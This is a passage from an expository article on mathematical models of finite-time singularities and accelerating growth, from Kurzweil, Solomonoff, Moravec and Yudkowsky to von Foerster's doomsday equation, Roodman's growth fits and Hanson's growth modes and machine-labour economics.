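At year 50 the double exponential is less than 5 per cent below the hyperbola, and historical estimates of population or output often have larger errors. Adjusting the constants can bring the curves even closer. If the double exponential's rate grows by 1.24 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, it meets the hyperbola at year 50 and stays within 1 per cent of it for the preceding fifty years. At year 100 the adjusted double exponential has reached about 7, while the hyperbola is infinite. A short, noisy record cannot show which curve is right.

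The predicted date is just as hard to determine. With *a* = 0.5, the quantity is 1.78 in year 50, only 11 per cent below the hyperbola, but it reaches infinity in year 200 instead of year 100.

### Kurzweil's shrinking intervals

In 2005 Kurzweil claimed that twenty years of progress at the year 2000's pace would take only fourteen years, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. *Appendix L*, an online supplement to a book by the historian Michael Bess, continues the halving through 3.5 years, 1.75 and so on. By the fifteenth step, nearly three decades on, as much technological change as in the whole twentieth century would happen in about eight hours. Bess attributed this absurdity to "the nature of exponential trends".

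The result is absurd, but exponential growth does not produce it. However many steps of 14, 7, 3.5 and so on one adds, the total stays below 28 years, so a series that kept halving without end would have a finite-time singularity in 2028. Kurzweil gave only the first two steps, and the rule he stated elsewhere, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, does not lead to endless halving. If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, the total progress after *t* years is

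P = (10/ln 2)(2^(t/10) − 1)

The first twenty years' worth of progress then takes about 12.5 years, the second 6.6, the third 4.5 and the fourth 3.4. The first two are close to Kurzweil's 14 and 7, but the later steps shrink more slowly than the halving those two suggest. Each takes roughly 14.4 years divided by its place in the series, so the fifteenth takes about eleven months. The sum of steps that shrink this slowly grows without limit, so they never converge on a finite date.

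The same formula gives less progress than two of Kurzweil's best-known figures. He predicted 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, but the formula gives about 14,800. He also expected a century of progress in 25 calendar years, but the formula gives 67 years of progress in that time and a full century in about 30. Counting each decade at the speed reached at its end roughly reproduces both of his figures. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make exactly 100, and ten whole decades make 20,460. Both methods give finite totals. The second overstates the total, although Kurzweil also believed that the acceleration was itself increasing, which would raise the true figure.

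Elsewhere in the essay, Kurzweil imagined a different process, in which a thousand scientists are a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. They make themselves a million times faster, after which an hour brings a century of progress. Each improvement shortens the time to the next, and whether such a process reaches infinity depends on how much harder the improvements get. His decade rule includes no such feedback, because the rate doubles every ten years however intelligent the researchers become.

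### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, put that feedback into equations long before the debate over Kurzweil. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do computer science. He called the size of the research community *c*, counting people and machines together, and the computing power that a dollar buys *x*. Both are 1 at the start. *R* is spending on machines, scaled so that with *R* = 1 a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community:

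dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. According to the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, so that a community of the original size would halve the cost every four years. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the *c*², the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff put this "infinity point" at 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays it by only about seventeen years. An exact solution makes each date about a tenth of a year earlier.

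He also tried realistic prices, guessing in 1985 that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars then and, after forty years of repeated halving, 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the infinity point around 2036, assuming someone had worked out by then how to make the machines think.

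Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. He identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he wrote that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Even so, he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the eleven years. People would then encounter a century's worth of advances, on the scale of relativity and lasers, in a single year.

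His own equations make the hundredfold figure doubtful. With *R* = 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity point, and a hundred times only about six weeks before it. At that stage the cost of computing has to halve every two weeks. A modern factory takes around three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished chips, so hardware could not improve that fast, and almost all the gains would have to come from software.

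The infinity comes from the assumption that more researchers make computing costs fall faster. Solomonoff made this effect proportional, but a weaker one would also produce an infinity. If the speed of the fall rose only with a small power of *c*, such as *c*^0.1, the combined equation would contain *c*^1.1 and would still reach infinity, though later. Hanson objected that improvements get harder, but this would remove the infinity only if the added difficulty cancelled all or nearly all of the effect.

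### Moravec's search for the boundary

Moravec's 1999 model had a stronger assumption, that every unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. With *W* for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed, the version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* where computers produce all new knowledge is

V = exp(W)

dW/dt = V

If *t* is time measured from the singularity, so that earlier dates are negative, the solution is *V* = −1/*t*. Speed is 0.1 when ten units of time remain, 1 when one unit remains, and infinite at zero.

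Moravec thought the first equation "surely too optimistic". He had pictured independent inventions, such as a sorting method that halves the amount of calculation, a chip design that gets twice the computing from the same number of gates, and a circuit technique that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together these multiply speed by eight. But much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing.

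So he weakened the assumption to see when the infinity would disappear. The curve still reached infinity when he replaced *W* in the exponent with its square root, and then with its fourth root. It also did so with *V* = *W*², which assumes that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Only at *V* = *W* did the curve become an ordinary exponential. He had expected no infinity anywhere between *W* and *W*², but he could not solve the equations for that range at the time.

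Four years later he had solved it. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (*n* + 1)/*n*, which gives

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

x = (n/(n − t))^n

for a quantity that starts at 1. The singularity comes at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 2 puts it at 1, an exponent of 1.1 at 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at 100. As *n* grows the date recedes, and only when *n* is infinite does the formula turn into *e*^*t* and the singularity vanish.

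He then tried factors based on the natural logarithm, which grow more slowly than any power. The equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + ln *x*) gives a double exponential, exp(*e*^*t* − 1), which is the middle curve in the table if one unit of *t* is a century. Squaring the bracket gives exp(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is infinite at *t* = 1. Nobody could measure the effect of knowledge on its own growth precisely enough to tell the two equations apart.

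Kurzweil argued for growth without a finite-time singularity in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. He found an exponent above 1 hard to justify in theory, but thought an exponent of 1 with a logarithmic factor was reasonable, using networks as his example. When the number of internet users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the value to each of them rises only logarithmically, so the total value grows as *n* log *n*. Under Metcalfe's law, an engineering rule of thumb, it grows as *n*². Applied to the growth rate of knowledge, Kurzweil's formula gives a double exponential and Metcalfe's gives a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil based his formula on the internet's value to him, which is a reasonable intuition about users but provides little evidence about how much research speeds up when researchers have better computers.

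Finney objected to Moravec's equations in November 1999. He thought the growth of knowledge would not stay proportional to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. Both problems are real, but whether they remove the singularity depends on their size. Suppose that computing power grows as *W*² and that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to the square root of computing power. The square root cancels the square, so growth is exponential. If the rate were proportional to the 0.6 power of computing power instead, returns would still diminish, but the overall exponent would be 1.2 and knowledge would again become infinite in a finite time.

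### Yudkowsky's halving series

The best-known version of the argument has no equations and comes from the essay "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky (1996) announced on 18 November 1996 in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the essay's opening in a later wording, which also appears in Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. The opening starts with "Computing speed doubles every two years", then changes the interval to two years of work, and then to two *subjective* years of work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months, and so on.

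The total comes to four years because the machines in the story work at a constant speed until each doubling is finished. If they used every small gain at once, speed *s* would follow

ds/dt = ((ln 2)/2)s²

and become infinite after 2.9 years. One factor of *s* is there because improvements are proportional to the speed already reached, and the other because faster machines fit more work into a calendar year.

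The infinity depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work, two subjective years. If each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, each would take two calendar years and growth would be exponential. If each took one and a half times as much, the calendar times would shrink by a quarter at each step and add up to eight years. The infinity therefore disappears if the work at least doubles each time, but improvements can get a good deal harder before that happens.

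Yudkowsky projected that computing speeds would match an estimate of the brain's raw processing power in 2021. Adding four years puts the singularity in 2025. The fact that both years have passed does not test the series, because it begins with machines that can do all the research humans do, and processing power alone is not enough to produce such machines.

Yudkowsky conceded in 1998 that the scenario was not plausible, because nobody could justifiably assume that the doubling time would stay fixed forever or that machines would have exactly human abilities. Yet he called it a pessimistic projection, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence as opposed to speed. The series supports his claim that the record of human progress is no guide to progress by machines, but only if the machines do enough of the research to set its pace.

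### What the infinity means

Some economists avoid the problem by choosing equations that rule it out. Sandberg describes a paper that accepts a model of knowledge as plausible only if knowledge stays finite at every future date and did not start from zero at some past date. In the equation with the power 1 + *a*, only *a* = 0 meets both conditions, so the paper concludes that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg answered that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time.

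The date when a hyperbola reaches infinity is the latest the model could hold, and a hyperbola that fits the present would probably fail well before then. In the worked example, growth is 2 per cent a year in year 50, 10 per cent in year 90 and 100 per cent in year 99. Long before year 99, building things, training people or running experiments would take longer than the curve allows.

A model of cities that Sandberg describes includes one such limit. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per head, so the equation has an exponent above 1 and growth heads for infinity while resources last. In the model, resources run short first, and the city then collapses unless an innovation raises the limit and starts a new cycle. Each cycle begins with a larger city and is shorter than the one before, so innovations would have to come ever faster and, eventually, infinitely fast.

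## Has long-run human growth been hyperbolic?

World population grew almost hyperbolically from about 1700 until the 1960s, and its growth has slowed since. Figures from before 1700 are so uncertain that several kinds of curve fit them. The dispute is over whether the modern acceleration continued an ancient pattern or began with the industrial revolution.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and attract predators. The result is an S-curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. A larger population can work together better against natural hazards, so the growth rate might rise with the population.

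The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copied from the others. With *N* for the number of people, *t* for the date and *c*, *k* and *K* as constants, their equation and its solution are

dN/dt = cN^(1 + 1/k)

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

On this curve, the population becomes infinite at *t*₀. The best fit put *k* at 0.990, *K* at 179 billion and *t*₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The population estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of the curve. Because *k* is so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left before *t*₀.

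The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday and, in 2026, a Friday. The physicist Yakovenko calls the choice of day a joke in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Von Foerster's paper is playful throughout. Its best-known line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". Run backwards, the formula gives about 200,000 people a million years ago and puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But von Foerster and his colleagues did want governments to control population. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", analogous to a thermostat, to hold the average family to slightly more than two children.

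They also claimed that earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the figures available in their day: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

### How the forecast failed

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
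| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Its growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, when the formula implied only about 1.5 per cent, so the population rose above the predicted level. From the mid-1970s it grew more slowly than the formula implied. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still above the predicted level in 1994, about halfway to the date, but it fell below soon afterwards.

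The predicted doomsday, 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. The original paper's margin of error runs until 2032, but the formula had already been badly wrong for two decades. Some reports, such as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, said that von Foerster had assumed exponential growth. Exponential growth would not have implied a doomsday; at 2 per cent a year from 1960, it would have produced about 11 billion people by 2026.

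The last part of the curve was biologically impossible, because eighteen months before the date the population would have had to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Actual growth slowed long before it reached that limit because of the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first, and the population grows quickly until birth rates fall too.

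Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports the views of Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna. He attributes the rapid growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children die, further falls in child mortality add little to growth. Parents also want fewer children than they used to, and in surveys people almost everywhere say they would like about two. In Ediev's view, the "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for regulating population, turned out to be built into people. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

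The doomsday equation has no term for any of this, since population is its only variable. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the same article, says the mathematics was sound but the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic change as a timeless law. He warns against making the same mistake with falling birth rates. As an example, he extends Japan's present decline until nobody is left on Earth.

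Yakovenko's own forecast shows how hard it is to replace the hyperbola with another curve. He added a term that keeps the curve from reaching infinity, and the result fits the figures from 1700 to 2023 well. But it also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, and the world, growing by about 70 million people a year, will pass that number before the end of 2026. The United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026).

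### More people, more ideas

The failure of the date did not disprove the mechanism, and Ediev thinks the close historical fit may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge. The economist Michael Kremer stated the mechanism more clearly in 1993. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a field or a tool. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a larger population has more useful ideas, and everyone benefits from each one.

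In the simplest version of Kremer's model, *P* is population, *A* is the level of technology and land is fixed. Better technology raises income per person, and crowding on the land lowers it:

income per person = AP^(−b)

where *b* is a number between 0 and 1. Whenever income rises above subsistence, people have more surviving children until it falls back. Income therefore stays constant, which means that *A* must grow *b* times as fast as *P* in percentage terms. If technology's growth rate is *gP*, because more people have more ideas, then

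(1/P) dP/dt = (g/b)P

The percentage growth rate is proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with *k* equal to 1.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, considers him the only earlier writer to have tested such a model with proper statistical methods. Kremer examined how well the population at each date predicted its growth until the next, rather than fitting a curve to population over time. Using the data up to 1960, he found that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.22. Another version gave a power of 1.03, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. He was trying to explain the past and did not estimate when the model would reach infinity.

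His other test used regions that had lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. As predicted, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had only simple tools, and on tiny Flinders Island people had died out.

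This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because it does not depend on fitting a curve to a single history. But it has only five cases, and larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Roodman considered testing his own model on separate regions but gave up, because Eurasia dominates the world total, so its figures add little to the world figures, and those for the Americas before 1500 are too few and too uncertain.

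Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues in Moscow used two equations in the 2000s, with *S* for what each person produces above subsistence and *a* and *b* as constants:

dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bSN

Since *S* and *N* grow in a fixed ratio, *S* is roughly proportional to *N*, and the rate of population growth is roughly proportional to *N*². Total surplus output, *S* times *N*, is also roughly proportional to *N*², so it rises even more steeply than population. They fitted a curve with this shape to estimates of world output from the year 1 to 1973, and it reached infinity in 2005. In the model, population and output reach infinity at the same time, but the separate fits put the two dates about twenty years apart. In a fuller version they added literacy, which spreads as people grow richer and lowers the birth rate, so that the model includes the demographic transition and no longer reaches infinity.

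Kremer had also extended his model to allow for falling birth rates at high incomes. A commenter on *Modeling the human trajectory* found the need for this extension unsurprising, because models of early growth normally stop working at some point.

### From population to output

If people are no longer the fastest-growing part of the loop, total output might be a better measure. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted curves to world population, economic output and stock market indices. Their basic curve, like von Foerster's, is a power of the time remaining before a critical date, but they added waves that get closer together as that date approaches. The fits to population and to the economic indices gave the same critical date, 2052, give or take ten years. They explained the agreement with a model in which population, capital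 and technology drive one another to infinity, although none would reach it alone.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A curve with more adjustable parameters fits more easily, and the waves add several. Even without the waves, population figures hardly constrain the date. As Yakovenko points out, Johansen and Sornette tried fixing the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the curve fitted each time with only a small change in the exponent, which was 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. They thought the date marked a change of regime and that the transition might already have begun.

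David Roodman, a researcher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit such a curve to output. His model can be written informally as

growth rate = sy^B + δ + random shock

Here *y* is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The constant *s* scales the feedback, and *δ* stands for steady gains or losses such as wear and tear. *B* matters most, because any value above zero sends the curve to infinity. Earlier writers had mostly fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated the gaps as errors. In Roodman's model, each shock affects later growth. An epidemic, for example, might delay an invention and everything that depended on it. Roodman looked for the parameter values that made the recorded history most likely.

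With data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In half of the futures the model generates from 2019 onwards, output becomes infinite by 2047, though this date depends a good deal on the data. If the model is correct, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹.

| Data | Median year of infinite output or population |
|---|---|
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |
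| The same, from 1 million BCE | 2041 |
| The same, from 1 million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000 only | 2031 |
| Another economist's output series, to 2000 | 2022 |
| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

Adding 19 years of data pushed the predicted explosion back 16 years, from 2031 to 2047, because the model predicts faster growth than has occurred. Ignoring the shocks, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of the growth rate and *B*. For that to happen 28 years after 2019, the economy would already have to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 per cent a year, and at that rate output would become infinite about fifty years after 2019.

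Roodman himself reported that output rose faster during the industrial revolution than his model predicted, and fell increasingly below its predictions from 1960 onwards. He also did not believe that output would become infinite, which would violate the laws of physics. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output in one simulation soared and then crashed to zero. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

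Roodman's theoretical argument is harder to dismiss than his date. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something, usually population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If output feeds back into every input, growth almost always either speeds up or dies away. But income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, even as population growth fell to a quarter of its former rate. He knew of no equally simple theory that explains why.

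### Can anything replace people in the loop?

The economist Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, found it less puzzling that growth in the leading economies has not accelerated since about 1880. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he argued that in the most plausible models each new idea takes more effort to find than the last, so even steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers. In these models, growth speeds up only if extra output also produces extra people, and the demographic transition broke that link.

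The loop could start again if something other than people did the inventing. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) described the slowdown in population growth as having cancelled the singularity. In his view, the machinery of the industrial revolution had partly made up for the slowdown, but turning wealth into research still took people. AI might turn money into researchers directly. One reader added that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people would no longer limit the number of minds.

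This defence explains why the curve failed and how it might resume, but the historical record can't confirm it, because people did all the research in the centuries the data cover. The record can at most show that more researchers brought faster growth. Whether machines would have the same effect depends on how much of the research they can do and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

### How much of the record is guesswork?

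The dispute so far rests on the assumption that growth had been accelerating for thousands of years. The researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned this in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020). He argued that the ancient figures are largely guesses, and that the remaining data fit a single change in the growth rate at the industrial revolution about as well as they fit a continuous acceleration.

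Roodman's description of his sources supports much of the complaint. Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but mostly because their authors copied and adjusted one another's figures. One modern database puts the uncertainty at 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. For earlier dates, researchers multiply a guess at population density by a guess at the area people occupied. One widely used figure, half a million people in the Old Stone Age, appears to be an arithmetic mistake, since Roodman multiplied the same two guesses and got 9.65 million.

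Estimates of output are worse. Roodman had figures for average income in the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and assumed $400 a year for 10,000 BCE. For other dates before 1500, he assumed that income had risen in step with population. His output series for most of history is therefore largely derived from his population series, so it can't provide independent evidence of a feedback between the two. Scholars also infer some ancient populations from how many people a given kind of farming could feed, which builds a link between technology and population into the data.

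Roodman checked whether errors of this size would change his results by first lowering every figure, then raising every figure, by an amount that depended on its uncertainty. The date stayed between 2043 and 2050, and *B* between 0.49 and 0.62. The result therefore survives if the old figures are all too high or all too low, but he didn't test what happens if some are too high and others too low, and errors of that kind could create or hide an acceleration.

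Yakovenko's fits give Garfinkel partial support. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew almost exponentially, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then sped up gently, and a curve fitted to the data before 1700 reaches infinity only in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year suddenly rose about fourfold, and the later data fit a second curve that reaches infinity in 2030. If population had stayed on the first curve, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today. So the famous date of 2026 comes mainly from the last three centuries of data. Yakovenko links the change around 1693 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, but he also finds some acceleration before it, which a single change of rate would not produce.

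In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to output (a *B* of exactly 1), although Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 would also lead to infinity. He also complained that Garfinkel never specified how large and how regular the errors in the data should be. Without those assumptions, nobody can say which of two curves fits better, because any curve fits if one allows enough error. Another commenter added that a theory with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust than a single hyperbola, so it should have to fit better to be preferred.

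These replies weaken Garfinkel's case against hyperbolic growth but don't establish that growth was hyperbolic. Roodman conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all the episodes may be over. His favourite part of Garfinkel's paper was a survey of radiocarbon evidence, which suggests that the adoption of farming brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions. He also doubted that elaborate mathematics could do much better than informal argument with such poor data. Garfinkel's best guess was that growth before modern times was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its rate in each era.

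Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes. Roodman thought that even a history of separate jumps would not settle how growth will go in the future. In Hanson's version of that history, each growth mode is much faster than the last, and if the jumps kept coming closer together, they too would end in a singularity.

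## Could the economy jump to a faster rate without a singularity?

Growth could speed up enormously without becoming infinite if the economy moved from one exponential rate to a higher one and stayed there. Robin Hanson thought this had already happened at least twice, with farming and then with industry, and that it might happen again. Such a jump would break the trend, unlike Kurzweil's smooth curve, but output would still be finite at every date. Max More's "Surge" was a similar idea without the numbers. Hanson called these jumps "singularities", meaning abrupt departures from earlier trends.

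### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised several times up to December 2000, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. The economist Brad De Long had worked out most of the older figures from population estimates, so they are no more reliable than those estimates. Hanson's preferred model has three growth modes. For comparison, he added a much older trend, the growth of the largest animal brains, which isn't a measure of output.

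| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145-fold |

The last row looks wrong, because world output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and industry was hardly new. The explanation lies in how he joined the modes together. If *x* is what the old mode would produce and *y* what the new one would, total output is

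(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to the faster mode, and an *a* close to zero makes the change gradual. Hanson's best fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He suggested that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories, which supplied better tools to farms. On this reading, the industrial revolution was only about half finished in 2000, and growth still had some way to rise.

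He also had to explain why nobody had used the faster mode earlier. His simplest answer was that a new mode can work only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode then begins as a small sector growing at its own speed inside the old economy, and nobody notices it in the totals until it is large.

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his curve should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. A plain sum of four exponentials, also with eight, did almost as well, though it needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret.

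Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. Output grew 37-fold. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, while the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold. Since 2000 the preferred version has instead overestimated growth. It implies growth of about 5 per cent a year in 2000, rising to 5.5 per cent in 2020, well above the actual 3.7 per cent.

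### How fast would the next mode be?

Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble an earlier one. If industry's doubling time of 6.3 years shrank by the same factor as in one of the three past jumps, the new doubling time would be 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In his example, the change first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

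The similar estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks make the forecast look more precise than it is. The sum of four exponentials fits the same data about equally well, and applying the same method to it gives new doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years.

To date the next transition, he assumed that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of output. By that rule the industrial mode should have ended in 1976 or 1996, or in 2072 if it lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. The forecast rests on two economic transitions, plus one from animal brains to human hunting bands that may not belong in the same series. Two cases can show that a jump is possible, but they provide very little evidence about how much the next one might differ.

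Hanson's forecast also changed considerably between drafts. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave an expected doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within fifty years. In March 2000, under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson told the Extropians that the revised paper "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. By December he was writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days. When he later restated the forecast in *Testing My Growth Model* as a change "within a century or so", a reader objected that this was hardly a prediction, because almost everyone who heard it would be dead before they could check.

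An endless series of such jumps would again lead to infinity, but Hanson thought such a series unreasonable. He expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

### Machines as workers

Hanson suggested that machines able to do a worker's job could make an economy double in weeks or months. His *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* extends a standard growth model by distinguishing ordinary computers, which make human workers more productive, from intelligent machines, which can replace them. In the model, nobody builds intelligent machines until they cost less than the workers they would replace.

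In his example, a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.25 per cent. The same increase in ordinary capital raises it by 0.5 per cent, and in computers by 0.02 per cent. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year and general technology improves by 1 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, a fall of 34.7 per cent a year when compounded continuously. As long as people do the work, steady growth is

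(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

The division is there because part of any extra output goes into new capital, which raises output again. Once machines can do everything workers do, labour becomes another thing that computers supply. Its weight of 0.25 moves from the slowly growing population to the rapidly falling price:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years because it can now manufacture the one input that used to grow slowly. Technology still improves at the same rates, and the machines are no smarter than the people they replace.

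Wages rise for a long time and then fall. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year, and a machine that could do the same job costs $800,000 a year, a price that halves every two years. For about seven years the machine costs more than the worker, whose pay rises along with output per person. After that no employer will pay more for the person than for the machine, so the wage also halves every two years. People who owned a fixed share of the capital could still become much richer.

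Hanson also looked at what happens if machines take over jobs gradually. Suppose jobs are ranked by how large an advantage people have over machines, and that this advantage is three times as large a quarter of the way from the top as it is a quarter of the way from the bottom. Machines could then go from doing 25 per cent of jobs to 75 per cent in four years, provided output per person grew by 22 per cent a year.

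Growth settles at a new steady rate in this model only because Hanson assumed diminishing returns and had technology improve at a fixed pace whatever the economy did. In a variation where technology improves with production experience, lowering labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 no steady rate exists, and growth keeps accelerating. His case for a jump without a finite-time singularity therefore depends on how strongly output feeds back into technology, a feedback he left out to keep his estimates conservative.

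### The article of 2008

*Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum, combined the two arguments. Hanson used diminishing returns to rule out most candidates for the next jump. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing cheaper, and that was less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages were about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so only something that replaced or greatly improved human labour could change the overall growth rate.

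He pictured tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. So far the sea had covered a few low-lying jobs, and those still on dry land had become more valuable. But if many human jobs form a wide plateau, a small further rise could flood most of them at once. He thought this likely if the first capable machines were computer copies of human brains, since a copy would be about as good as a person at nearly everything.

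Hanson expected growth to speed up 60- to 250-fold. An economy doubling every 15 years would then double every three weeks to three months, not every week to month as he wrote. His range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, which comes from his fitted model but is faster than the world economy has ever grown. His date of around 2075 doesn't fit a 15-year doubling time either. He counted ten doublings in the industrial era and allowed sixteen, and the remaining six would last into the 2090s.

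Vinge praised the article in a comment that Hanson quoted on his blog. Vinge said the economic approach had produced "spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", although he thought some weirdness inevitably got into the later part, which describes billions of tiny robots living in skyscrapers on subsistence wages. Hanson was displeased that his editors had strengthened one of his claims. His draft said that the economy "may" go through a change as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but the printed version said he expected a more dramatic one.

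### Nordhaus's tests

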